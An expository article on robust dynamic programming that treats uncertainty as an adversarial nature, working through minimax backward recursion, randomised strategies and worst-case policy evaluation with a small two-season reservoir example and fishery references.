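# Robust Dynamic Programming Against an Adversarial Nature

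## Sequential decisions under uncertainty and the idea of nature as an opponent

Robust dynamic programming is a method for planning a series of decisions when the planner does not know, or does not trust, the probabilities of the events between decisions. It modifies ordinary dynamic programming to find the plan with the best guaranteed result, rather than the best average result under given probabilities. The planner treats rainfall, fish growth or customer demand as the moves of an imagined opponent, nature, who tries to make the planner do badly and may pick anything within limits that the planner sets in advance.

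### A reservoir with two seasons left

A small invented reservoir holds at most two units of water. At the start of each season, the manager reads the level (0, 1 or 2), releases a whole number of units to farmers, who want two, and then waits for an inflow of 0, 1 or 2 units. Water that does not fit spills over and floods land downstream. The cost each season is 0 for releasing two units, 1 for releasing one, and 4 for releasing none, plus 2 for each unit spilled. Two seasons remain, and water left over at the end has no value.

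The level is the *state*, which is what the manager knows at the start of a period that matters for the future. The release is the *decision*. The inflow is the *disturbance*, and each value it can take is an *outcome*. The number of periods is the *horizon*. A *policy* is a rule that gives a decision for every state and period. It is more than a schedule of releases because the manager reads the gauge again before the second release and can react to the first season's inflow.

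*Playing games against nature* (Ermon, Conrad and colleagues, 2012) models a fishery with the same structure, taking the stock of fish as the state and the year's catch as the decision. A growth function determines next year's stock from the fish left in the water and a disturbance such as water temperature. The objective is to maximise rewards, as in most of this literature, whereas in the reservoir problem it is to minimise costs. Changing the sign converts one into the other.

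In symbols, the state moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$ after decision $u_t$ and disturbance $w_t$, at a cost $c(x_t, u_t, w_t)$. For the reservoir,

$$f(x,u,w) = \min(2,\; x-u+w), \qquad c(x,u,w) = (2-u)^2 + 2\max(0,\; x-u+w-2).$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later costs. Ermon and colleagues set it to $1/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount rate. Alternatively, $1-\gamma$ can be read as the chance that the process stops after any given period. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces this reading to the 1950s. Discounting hardly matters over two seasons, so the reservoir example uses $\gamma = 1$.

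### Solving from the last period backwards

Suppose past records suggest that inflows of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A best single estimate of this kind is the *nominal distribution*. The ordinary recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is then

$$V_t(x) = \min_{u} \sum_{w} p(w)\,\bigl[\,c(x,u,w) + \gamma\, V_{t+1}\bigl(f(x,u,w)\bigr)\bigr],$$

with $V = 0$ once the horizon has passed. $V_t$ is the *value function*, here the lowest expected total cost from state $x$ in period $t$ onwards. A policy that attains the minimum in every state and period is an *average-case policy*.

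In the last season the manager has nothing to save for and releases everything, which costs 4 from an empty reservoir, 1 from level 1 and 0 from level 2. In the first season, releasing both units from a full reservoir costs nothing immediately and leaves next season's level equal to the inflow, so the expected later cost is $\tfrac14\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 0 = 1.5$. Releasing one unit costs 1 immediately and an expected 0.75 later, because a drought leaves the level at 1 and a heavy inflow causes a spill, for a total of 1.75. Releasing nothing costs 6. The average-case policy therefore empties a full reservoir in the first season. The same arithmetic gives expected costs of 2.5 from level 1 and 5.5 from level 0.

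The manager can work backwards because the best last-season release depends only on the water level at the start of that season, not on how the water got there. And since total cost is a sum, reducing the cost of the remaining seasons always reduces the total. The manager can therefore choose the best last-season release for every level before knowing which level will occur, and then use the three numbers 4, 1 and 0 in place of that season. Working forwards fails because the value of a saved unit depends on later decisions that the manager has not yet worked out.

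The recursion takes far less computation than evaluating every policy. The reservoir allows six release rules per season, which gives 36 policies over two seasons and about 60 million over ten. The recursion needs six evaluations per season, or 60 over ten.

### What the planner has to know

Every version of the problem needs the function $f$, the costs and a state that the manager can observe, but the versions differ in the information they require about the disturbance.

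A probabilistic model requires the planner to assign a probability to every outcome. If decisions influence the disturbance, the planner needs a separate distribution for each possible decision. LaValle (2020) points out in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* that this requires many independent trials of each one. Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely when data are lacking does not solve this problem, and LaValle calls conclusions drawn from that assumption dangerous.

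An *outcome set* requires the planner to know much less. The planner lists the inflows that could occur without assigning them probabilities. Ermon and colleagues do this in their fishery model, assuming nothing about the distribution of growth conditions except its support, the range of values that can occur. The resulting guarantee holds only for outcomes on the list, so it fails in the worst drought of the century if the planner left that drought out.

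The remaining option, between these two, is for the planner to specify an *uncertainty set*, a collection of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the set contains every distribution whose entries lie within some $\epsilon$ of the observed frequencies, with a smaller $\epsilon$ for transitions that appear more often in the data. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, builds such sets from statistical confidence regions, so the planner supplies data and a confidence level. Iyengar also follows a convention from decision analysis in which "uncertainty" refers to random events with known probabilities and "ambiguity" to unknown probabilities.

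If an uncertainty set has only one member, the distribution is known. A set that contains every distribution on the listed inflows gives the same worst case as the outcome set, because nature can put all the probability on the most harmful inflow.

### Wald's rule and the game against nature

Without probabilities the manager cannot compute an average and needs some other way to rank decisions. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed ranking each decision by its worst outcome and taking the one whose worst outcome is least bad. For rewards this is the *maximin* rule, since it maximises a minimum. For a cost $L(u,w)$ and an outcome set $W$ it becomes *minimax*:

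$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\; \max_{w \in W}\; L(u,w).$$

The full reservoir shows how much the rule can differ from averaging. The table gives the total cost over both seasons for each first-season release. Emptying the reservoir in the last season never causes a spill, so for a given first-season release, the total cost depends only on the first inflow.

| First release | Inflow 0 | Inflow 1 | Inflow 2 | Worst cost | Expected cost |
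|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 unit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 0 units | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Under Wald's rule the manager releases one unit and holds one back. This raises the average cost by 0.25 and lowers the highest possible cost from 4 to 3. The worst inflow depends on the decision, since drought is worst after a release of two units and flood is worst after a release of one. The planner therefore has to work out the worst case separately for each decision and cannot fix a single worst inflow in advance.

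This dependence is what the picture of a game captures. The manager commits to a policy, nature sees it, and nature answers with the disturbances that hurt that policy most. Over several periods the manager's problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{w_1,\dots,w_T \in W}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, c\bigl(x_t, \pi_t(x_t), w_t\bigr).$$

The inner maximum is the *worst-case value* of the policy $\pi$, and a policy that minimizes it is a *robust policy*. A backward recursion also solves this problem, with a maximum in place of the expectation.

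The opponent is a way of computing a bound, and using it doesn't require believing that the weather is hostile. The statement "this release costs at most 3" covers every inflow on the list, so it holds whether the inflow comes from a random process, a mild climate or a saboteur. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture on the economists' version of the method, describes an imaginary opponent who helps the decision-maker construct bounds, and warns readers against thinking the decision-maker paranoid. When nature chooses from a set of distributions, the bound covers only the expected cost, so an unlucky draw can still cost more.

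The guarantee is also only as sensible as the set of possibilities it covers. Suppose a fishery planner allows for the possibility that every fish left in the water dies over the winter. Unharvested fish then have no guaranteed value, so the planner maximizes guaranteed profit by immediately catching every fish that sells for more than it costs to catch. Worst-case planning protects a stock only if the stock has some growth under every possibility in the set.

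### Why plan for the worst

One reason is that the probabilities may be wrong or unobtainable. Iyengar observes that planners usually estimate them from historical data and treat the estimates as exact, although a policy that is optimal for the estimates can do much worse if the true probabilities are slightly different. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) is motivated by the same problem.

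The reservoir has this weakness, because releasing both units beats releasing one only when drought is less than one and a half times as likely as a heavy inflow. If the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, releasing both has an expected cost of 2.0 and releasing one has an expected cost of 1.8, so releasing one is better. Twenty seasons of records would not reliably reveal the error, because with a true drought probability of 0.4, a manager would still see five or fewer droughts about one time in eight.

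Ermon and colleagues go further and argue that for some systems more data will not help. They cite the view that the predictability of marine ecosystems will "forever remain a chimera", and they describe cases of "radical uncertainty", such as disputes over climate change, in which nobody can assign probabilities. A planner with a short record, by contrast, has some information, which an uncertainty set preserves and an outcome set discards. Discarding it makes sense mainly where the record is little help in predicting the future.

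The other reason is that some losses are irreversible. Ermon and colleagues want policies that avoid catastrophic depletion, and they cite United Nations figures, current at the time, showing that 7% of marine fish stocks were depleted and another 17% were overexploited. According to LaValle, minimising expected cost makes most sense over many independent trials, where good and bad draws even out. A manager whose only fish stock collapses has no later trials to offset the loss.

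Irreversibility alone, though, is a weaker argument for the worst-case approach than it looks, because the ordinary recursion already accounts for collapse. The value function assigns the empty state its full future loss, and the recursion multiplies that loss by the probability of collapse. A planner who knew this probability could keep it and penalise collapse more heavily, as do the risk-sensitive methods that Ermon and colleagues mention. The case for the worst-case approach is strongest when an outcome is ruinous and nobody can estimate its probability well.

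### Origins

Wald developed the rule from 1939 onwards. According to Sniedovich, in *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, it adapts John von Neumann's maximin from game theory by treating uncertainty as the second player. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used theorems about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to prove that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, used axioms to study various criteria for games against nature. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, added time by studying games in which play moves from state to state and the two players' choices together determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Shapley proved that with discounting every such zero-sum game has a value, and that both players can secure it with strategies that depend only on the current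 state. Shapley's players choose simultaneously, whereas nature in a robust problem usually moves after the decision maker.

Control engineers, including Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes in 1971, studied systems whose disturbances they could bound but not describe with probabilities. Grand-Clément identifies Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) as the first paper on the version in which nature picks the probabilities. It gave algorithms for both a hostile nature and a helpful one. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the unknown probabilities by linear inequalities. Iyengar objected that this earlier work never explained how to construct the set of possible probabilities, though White and Eldeib had suggested confidence limits as a natural use of their inequalities.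 The modern theory dates from two 2005 journal papers, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and the other by Iyengar. Both papers described sets for which the robust problem takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one, and Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with finding them first. Iyengar's own contribution was to prove that the robust recursion gives the right answer under a condition called *rectangularity*, which requires that nature's choice of probabilities in one state or period not restrict its choices in any other.

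## Backward recursion when nature picks the worst outcome

Planning against the worst outcome on a list replaces the expectation with a maximum. This approach is older than the theory of uncertain probabilities. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces it to Hans Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis. In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (1973), Bertsekas and Rhodes proposed dynamic programming as a general way to solve such problems.

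### The recursion

Number the periods from 1 to $N$, and let $J_k(x)$ be the lowest total cost that the manager can guarantee from state $x$ at the start of period $k$. With $g$ for the cost of one period and $f$ as before,

$$J_k(x) = \min_{u \in U(x)}\; \max_{w \in W(x,u)}\; \bigl[\, g(x,u,w) + J_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u,w)\bigr) \bigr].$$

$U(x)$ is the set of feasible decisions in state $x$. $J_{N+1}(x)$ is the terminal cost of ending in state $x$, which is zero if whatever is left over has no value. The outcome set $W(x,u)$ may depend on the state and the decision, so a fishery planner can allow for weaker growth when the stock is small. Discounting multiplies $J_{k+1}$ by a factor $\gamma$. If the problem has rewards instead of costs, as in the fishery model of Ermon and colleagues, the minimum and the maximum swap.

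The maximisation over $w$ is the *inner problem*, nature's choice within one period. Nature maximises the sum of the immediate cost and the guaranteed cost from the next state, so the worst disturbance may not be the one that does the most immediate damage. For example, a drought that costs nothing now can be worse than a flood if it leaves the reservoir empty.

### Why the recursion gives the best guarantee

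A policy guarantees a cost if its total cost never exceeds that amount, whatever disturbances nature picks. Induction backward from the final stage proves that the recursion produces the smallest cost any policy can guarantee.

After the last period, only the terminal cost remains and no choices are left, so the claim holds for $J_{N+1}$. Suppose it holds for period $k+1$.

The manager can guarantee $J_k(x)$. Let $u^*$ be the decision that attains the minimum in the recursion. The manager takes $u^*$ and from then on follows a policy that guarantees $J_{k+1}$. For every disturbance $w$, the total is then at most

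$$g(x,u^*,w) + J_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u^*,w)\bigr) \;\le\; \max_{w'}\bigl[\,g(x,u^*,w') + J_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u^*,w')\bigr)\bigr] = J_k(x).$$

No policy can guarantee less. Take any policy at all, including one that remembers the whole history, and let $u$ be its decision in state $x$. Nature replies with the disturbance $\hat w$ that maximises the bracket for this $u$. Since $J_k(x)$ is the minimum of those maxima over all decisions,

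$$g(x,u,\hat w) + J_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u,\hat w)\bigr) \;\ge\; J_k(x).$$

By assumption, no way of playing the remaining periods guarantees a cost below $J_{k+1}$ from the new state, so nature can force at least that much later cost and a total of at least $J_k(x)$. The claim therefore holds for period $k$, and repeating the step proves it for each earlier period back to period 1. If there are infinitely many choices and the minimum or maximum doesn't exist, the same argument works up to an arbitrarily small error.

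The proof also shows that a policy based only on the current state can do as well as one based on the full history. The proof assumes that nature has the same options in a given state however the system got there. A constraint that links periods, such as a cap on the number of dry years, would violate this assumption.

*Dynamic Programming Lecture #6* proves the result differently, by changing the order of the minima and maxima. In a two-period problem the manager chooses both decision rules before nature does anything, which puts both minima in front of both maxima. The recursion has them alternating. To get from one to the other, the minimum over the second rule has to move past the maximum over the first disturbance. Such a swap usually changes the answer. It doesn't here, because the second decision is allowed to depend on what the first disturbance did:

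$$\min_{\mu(\cdot)}\; \max_{w}\; G\bigl(\mu(w), w\bigr) \;=\; \max_{w}\; \min_{u}\; G(u,w).$$

Choosing the best reply to every possible $w$ in advance gives the same result as waiting to see $w$ and then choosing the best reply. LaValle's *Nondeterministic case* starts from the alternating form and moves the current period's cost outside the later minima and maxima, because the later choices cannot affect that cost.

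Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, adds a way to bound the guaranteed cost that can be much easier than running the full recursion. It applies to problems in which nature can always keep a period's cost from being negative. If applying one step of the recursion to a guessed function $\hat V$ gives a result that is nowhere above $\hat V$ and nowhere below the terminal cost, then $\hat V$ is an upper bound on the guaranteed cost for every horizon.

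### The reservoir worked in full

The small reservoir still has a capacity of two units and possible inflows of 0, 1 and 2, but the costs are simpler. Farmers now need only one unit a season, so releasing no water costs 3 and releasing one or two units costs nothing. Each unit spilled still costs 2. Two seasons remain, and there is no terminal cost.

In the last season, an empty reservoir leaves the manager no choice, and the cost is 3. From level 1, the manager releases the unit so that even the largest inflow fits. From level 2, the manager releases both units, since releasing only one would risk a spill. The last-season values $J_2$ for levels 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 3, 0 and 0.

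The table gives the first-season calculation. Each entry is the first season's cost plus the value of $J_2$ at the level the inflow produces.

| Level | Release | Inflow 0 | Inflow 1 | Inflow 2 | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 7 + 0 = 7 | 7 |
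| 2 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 |

Taking the smallest worst cost at each level gives first-season values $J_1$ of 6, 3 and 2. The robust policy releases one unit in the first season if there is any water, and everything in the last season.

When the reservoir is full, nature again responds to a release of one unit with a flood, which spills one unit at a cost of 2. It responds to a release of two units with a drought, which leaves the reservoir empty for the last season at a cost of 3. The manager therefore releases one unit, because the spill has a lower cost than the shortage.

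That choice depends entirely on the two penalties. If the penalty for a spilled unit were more than 3, the robust release from a full reservoir would be two units, however rare floods were. Anyone using the method on a real reservoir has to justify the ratio between the penalties or avoid needing one. Orlovsky, Rinaldi and Soncini-Sessa, in *A Min-Max Approach to Reservoir Management*, treat meeting demand and preventing floods as two separate objectives, and apply the approach to Lake Como in northern Italy.

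Running the recursion further back gives guaranteed costs of 9, 6 and 4 with three seasons left, and 15, 12 and 9 with five. Releasing one unit from a full reservoir remains the robust choice in both cases. The worst outcome nature can pick after that release is still a flood with three seasons left, but it becomes a drought with five, because a half-full reservoir then has enough dry seasons ahead of it to cost more than an immediate spill.

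### Reacting to events or fixing a plan

Suppose the manager of the full reservoir had to announce both releases today and could not revise them. The announced amounts would have to be available whatever the inflow. If the first release were two units, the manager could not promise any release for the second season, because a drought would leave nothing to release.

The best such schedule releases one unit each season. Two floods in a row then cause two spills, for a total cost of 4. Every other feasible schedule can cost 7 or more. The robust policy guarantees a cost of at most 2, because after a first flood the manager sees a full reservoir, releases both units and has room for the second flood.

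The best policy can never do worse than the best schedule, because every schedule is a policy that gives the same release at every level. If only one inflow were possible, the two would tie, since there would be nothing to react to.

The same fact has an algebraic form, the *minimax inequality*:

$$\max_{w}\, \min_{u}\; G(u,w) \;\le\; \min_{u}\, \max_{w}\; G(u,w).$$

For any particular $u$ and $w$, $\min_{u'} G(u',w) \le G(u,w) \le \max_{w'} G(u,w')$. Since this holds for every $u$ and $w$, $\max_w \min_u G(u,w) \le \min_u \max_w G(u,w)$. The manager therefore does at least as well by choosing after nature as by choosing before it.

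### The order of moves

The minima and maxima, read from left to right, give the order in which the players commit. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, describe this order as a sequence of $2N+1$ moves. Nature picks the initial state, then the controller picks a decision, then nature picks a disturbance, and the last two steps repeat. Each side knows all earlier moves, so nature sees each decision before replying to it. Changing what either side sees can change the guaranteed cost.

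Suppose the manager gets a perfect forecast of the season's inflow before deciding on the release. Each period's problem then has the maximum on the outside:

$$\max_{w}\, \min_{u}\; \bigl[\,g(x,u,w) + J_{k+1}\bigl(f(x,u,w)\bigr)\bigr].$$

When the reservoir is full, the manager releases one unit if a drought is coming and both units if a flood is coming. This reduces the guaranteed cost over the two seasons from 2 to 0. From levels 0 and 1, the forecast does not lower the worst-case cost, because a drought causes damage that no release can prevent. Nature also moves first in allocation problems where the manager sees each request before answering it.

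In the remaining case, both sides move at once. Only four of the total costs then matter for the full reservoir, because an inflow of 1 never hurts a manager who releases something, and releasing nothing is never better than releasing two.

| First release | Drought (inflow 0) | Flood (inflow 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 3 | 0 |
| 1 unit | 0 | 2 |

No pair of choices in this table is stable. A manager who expects a flood releases two, but nature's best response to that is a drought. If the manager expects a drought and releases one, nature's best response is a flood. Zero-sum games often have this property, and the usual remedy is to randomise.

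### When randomising helps

Suppose the manager releases two units with probability $p$ and one unit otherwise, and nature chooses the inflow without seeing the release. The expected cost is $3p$ in a drought and $2(1-p)$ in a flood. Both equal 1.2 at $p = 2/5$, and any other $p$ makes one of them larger. Nature can also make the expected cost 1.2 for either release by choosing a drought with probability 2/5 and a flood otherwise, so 1.2 is the value of the simultaneous game. This lies between the cost of 0 that the manager can guarantee with a forecast and the cost of 2 when nature sees the release.

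Nature gains nothing from knowing the probability $p$, provided it does not know the result of the draw. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* credits von Neumann with the observation that a randomised strategy cancels the advantage an opponent gets from knowing the strategy. If nature does know the result, it answers a release of two with a drought and a release of one with a flood, and the expected cost becomes $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. The manager minimises this by setting $p = 0$, which means not randomising.

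The general reason fits in one line. Write $C(u,w)$ for the total cost and $p(u)$ for the probability of decision $u$. When nature sees the realised decision, the expected cost is

$$\sum_u p(u)\, \max_{w} C(u,w) \;\ge\; \min_u \max_w C(u,w),$$

because a weighted average cannot be smaller than its smallest term. When nature does not see it, the maximum moves outside the sum. Nature must then find one disturbance that does well against the whole mixture, and this can bring the expected cost below the right-hand side.

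*Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) proves that if nature observes the decisions, some non-random policy is always optimal, even when the manager has only imperfect information about the state. In one example, a manager has two actions, and nature chooses which one leads to a loss of 100. The manager always loses 100 if nature sees the action first, but can halve the expected loss by flipping a fair coin if it doesn't. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that a policy maker deciding whether to introduce a treatment has no reason to randomise if nature moves after the randomisation.

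The gains from randomizing can be large when nature does not see the outcome of the draw. In *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) give an example with rewards, in which a manager must choose one of five projects whose chances of success are uncertain. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of \$0.50 million. Choosing at random among three of the projects, with suitable probabilities, raises this to \$1.48 million.

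A reservoir manager who randomises the release keeps the expected cost at or below 1.2 for every inflow on the list, because rainfall does not depend on the random draw. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the actual cost. In a drought, the randomising manager has a 40% chance of incurring a cost of 3, whereas a manager who always releases one unit never incurs more than 2. A planner who wants to limit the actual cost should assume that nature sees the decision before choosing the inflow, even though real weather does not. The lower expected cost is a stronger reason to randomise for someone running many separate reservoirs, each with its own draw.

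### How much work the recursion takes

For each period, the recursion evaluates every combination of state, feasible decision and possible disturbance. The reservoir has six combinations of level and release and three inflows, so a season takes 18 evaluations, as in the table above. The total work grows linearly with the horizon, as in the ordinary recursion.

Adding resources is far more expensive. With $d$ such reservoirs, the manager needs a value for every combination of levels, and the inner problem has to consider every combination of inflows. One season then takes $18^d$ evaluations:

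| Reservoirs | States | Evaluations per season |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 324 |
| 5 | 243 | about 1.9 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 3.6 trillion |

Three levels per reservoir is very coarse. With 100 levels each, ten reservoirs have $10^{20}$ states, too many to store. Bellman called this growth in the number of states the curse of dimensionality, and it affects the ordinary recursion too. The worst-case version doesn't require joint probabilities for all the inflows, but it still has to search their combinations.

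If the reservoirs share nothing, the manager can solve each one separately, and ten of them take only 180 evaluations per season. If one weather system feeds them all, solving them separately still gives a valid upper bound on the total cost, because each policy's guarantee holds under every inflow. The bound may be too pessimistic, since it can combine a drought at one dam with a flood at the next. A shared canal is harder to handle, because the separately computed releases may together exceed its capacity.

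The structure of a problem can reduce the work within each step. Ermon and colleagues rewrite their recursion in terms of the stock left after the harvest, because nature's response depends only on that stock. In the reservoir, releasing two units from level 2 and releasing one from level 1 both leave it empty, so the manager can solve a single inner problem for both. Only three amounts of water can remain, which cuts the 18 evaluations to nine. The worst inflow is also always at one end of the range, because extra water reduces the risk of shortage until the reservoir is full and only adds to the spill after that. The manager therefore needs to check only the lowest and highest inflows, however finely the range is divided.

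Sometimes a formula can replace the table and cover infinitely many states. *Dynamic Programming Lecture #6* works through a system with $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, where the disturbance lies between $-1$ and $1$. Each of two periods costs $|x| + \tfrac32|u|$, and the terminal cost is $|x|$. In the last period the best decision is to do nothing, which gives a guaranteed cost of $2|x|+1$. In the first period it is to cancel the deviation completely with $u=-x$, which gives $\tfrac52|x|+3$. The decisions differ because correcting a deviation adds one and a half times its size to the total cost, while leaving it uncorrected adds twice its size in the first period but only its size in the last.

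Linear systems with quadratic costs allow something similar in many dimensions. *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) limits the size of the disturbance in each period and attaches a multiplier to that limit, which penalises larger disturbances. The planner then chooses $N$ multipliers, one per period, while a backward formula updates an $n \times n$ matrix, where $n$ is the dimension of the state. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (2026) proves by induction that the remaining optimisation is convex, so any local optimum is also global. The matrix has $n^2$ entries, whereas a table would grow exponentially with $n$.

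This kind of convexity helps because ordinary local search can fail on minimax problems. Rawlings and Mannini quote Witsenhausen's 1968 warning that "a global minimax need not be a local minimax." A method that looks for a point where neither side gains from a small change can miss the robust decision, because nature's best reply may jump from one extreme to the other. The reservoir has a discrete version of this problem. The robust decision is to release one unit, and nature's best reply is a flood. But a manager who knew that a flood was coming would release two units, so the two choices are not best replies to each other. According to Rawlings and Mannini, this difficulty caused many early methods to fail and stalled progress in the field.

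A less ambitious goal can also make the calculation easier. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) ask only whether the controller can keep the state inside a target region, so the recursion tracks a set of safe states instead of a cost for each state. Working backwards, it counts a state as safe if some decision leads to a safe state at the next stage under every disturbance. For linear systems, they approximate these sets with ellipsoids, which take far fewer numbers to describe than the exact sets. In the reservoir example, if the target is to avoid every penalty, levels 1 and 2 are safe at the start of the last season. With two seasons left, no level is safe, as the guaranteed costs of 6, 3 and 2 imply.

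The state can also grow because the controller has to learn about the system. In Rantzer's problem, nature chooses fixed features of the system that the controller doesn't know, so the state must include a summary of past data. For a system described by ten numbers, that summary is a symmetric matrix with 465 distinct entries, and no table could cover its possible values. Rantzer still finds an exact formula for the guaranteed cost, but only for a narrow class of systems in which control isn't penalized and the controller observes the full state.

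## Measuring how badly a given policy can do

A manager who already has a rule for running the reservoir, such as an old habit or a policy tuned to average inflows, may want to know how badly it can perform before deciding whether to replace it. The rule's worst-case value comes from the same backward recursion that finds a robust policy, but without the minimum over decisions, because the rule already specifies them.

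### Nature's own dynamic program

Let $\pi_k(x)$ be the decision that the policy $\pi$ prescribes in state $x$ and period $k$. The highest total cost that nature can cause from there onwards is

$$J_k^{\pi}(x) = \max_{w \in W(x,\pi_k(x))} \bigl[\, g(x,\pi_k(x),w) + J_{k+1}^{\pi}\bigl(f(x,\pi_k(x),w)\bigr) \bigr],$$

where $J_{N+1}^{\pi}$ is again the terminal cost. Only nature still has choices to make, so this is an ordinary dynamic program with a single player, and the manager's policy is simply part of the system that nature controls. Grand-Clément calls it the adversarial MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a system whose next state depends only on the current state, the decision and chance. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, call it "nature's cost-minimizing MDP", because their manager collects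 rewards and nature counts those rewards as costs.

To find the worst sequence as well as its cost, the planner stores the outcome that attains the maximum for each state and period. Starting from the actual initial state, the planner looks up the stored outcome, works out the next state, and repeats until the final period. If several outcomes tie, there is more than one worst sequence.

The reservoir has three levels and three possible inflows, so finding a given policy's worst case takes nine evaluations per season, half as many as finding the best policy. Ten seasons take 90 evaluations. Running the policy through every possible ten-season sequence of inflows would take 59,049 runs.

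An infinite horizon has no last period to start from, but if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the planner can start from any guess and apply the recursion repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Suppose the manager of a full reservoir releases one unit every season for as long as there is water, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from a guess of zero, 55 passes bring every value within 0.1 of its true value. The worst-case cost is 24.3, which occurs in an endless drought, compared with 20 in endless floods.

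An alternative is to fix a reply for nature in every state, compute the resulting costs, improve the replies, and repeat. Satia and Lave used this procedure in 1973, but Iyengar objected that they had not shown that it converges. Grand-Clément shows that its error also shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ at each step. Both methods need nature's choices in different states to be independent. Without that condition, evaluating even a single policy can be computationally intractable.

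### Three policies for a full reservoir

Suppose the reservoir starts full with two seasons left, and inflows of 0, 1 and 2 have nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. As before, a season without a release costs 3 and each spilled unit costs 2. The robust policy releases one unit in the first season and everything in the second. The average-case policy for these probabilities releases everything in both seasons. A third policy releases one unit each season.

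The habit's last-season values differ from those of the other two. An empty reservoir costs 3 and a reservoir at level 1 costs nothing, but a full one can cost 2, because releasing one unit leaves room for only one unit of inflow. In the first season, the habit leaves one unit in the reservoir. A drought then costs 0 now and 0 later. An inflow of 1 fills the reservoir and costs 0 now and up to 2 later. A flood also fills it, and costs 2 now and up to 2 later. The worst total is 4, and the stored outcomes show that two floods in a row cause it.

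The earlier calculation for a full reservoir also gives the worst costs of the other two policies. The robust policy's worst cost is 2, which occurs in a flood, and the average-case policy's is 3, which occurs in a drought.

| First inflow | Probability | Robust policy | Average-case policy | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0, or 2 if a flood follows |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2, or 4 if a flood follows |
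| **Worst cost** | | **2** | **3** | **4** |
| **Mean cost** | | **0.6** | **0.3** | **1.14** |

The means use a probability-weighted average instead of the maximum. The mean is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ for the robust policy and $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ for the average-case policy. The habit's mean is 0.6 for the first season. Its reservoir is full again with probability 0.9, so the second season adds $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 2 = 0.54$.

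Choosing the robust policy over the average-case policy therefore lowers the worst cost from 3 to 2 but raises the mean from 0.3 to 0.6. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a cost of 3 would be and how much the manager trusts the probabilities. If the flood probability is 0.3 but the true drought probability is above 0.2, rather than the assumed 0.1, the robust policy also has the lower mean.

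No such argument justifies the habit in this problem. Its worst-case and mean costs are both the highest of the three policies, and for every pair of inflows it costs at least as much as the robust policy. How it compares with the average-case policy depends on the horizon. Over four seasons the habit costs at most 8, while releasing everything each time can cost 9, because holding a unit back postpones the first shortage.

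Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study this kind of tradeoff in general. They call a policy Pareto efficient if it has the best nominal performance among all policies with the same worst-case performance. In one example, a manager decides at each stage whether to replace a machine or keep running it, and the running cost lies in an interval that widens as the machine wears. They computed the whole range of efficient policies, so the manager can also choose one between the two extremes. From one end of the range to the other, the nominal cost rises 12%, from about 16.8 to 18.8, and the worst-case cost falls 12%, from about 29.3 to 25.7.

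### Each policy has its own worst case

Organisations often test plans against a fixed scenario, such as the driest years anyone remembers. In the reservoir example, the average-case policy loses 3 over two dry seasons and the other two policies lose nothing, so this test doesn't separate the habit from the robust policy. Over two floods, the average-case policy loses nothing, the robust policy loses 2 and the habit loses 4, so the average-case policy ranks first in a flood test. To compare guarantees, the planner has to run the recursion separately for each policy, with nature choosing the worst outcomes for that policy.

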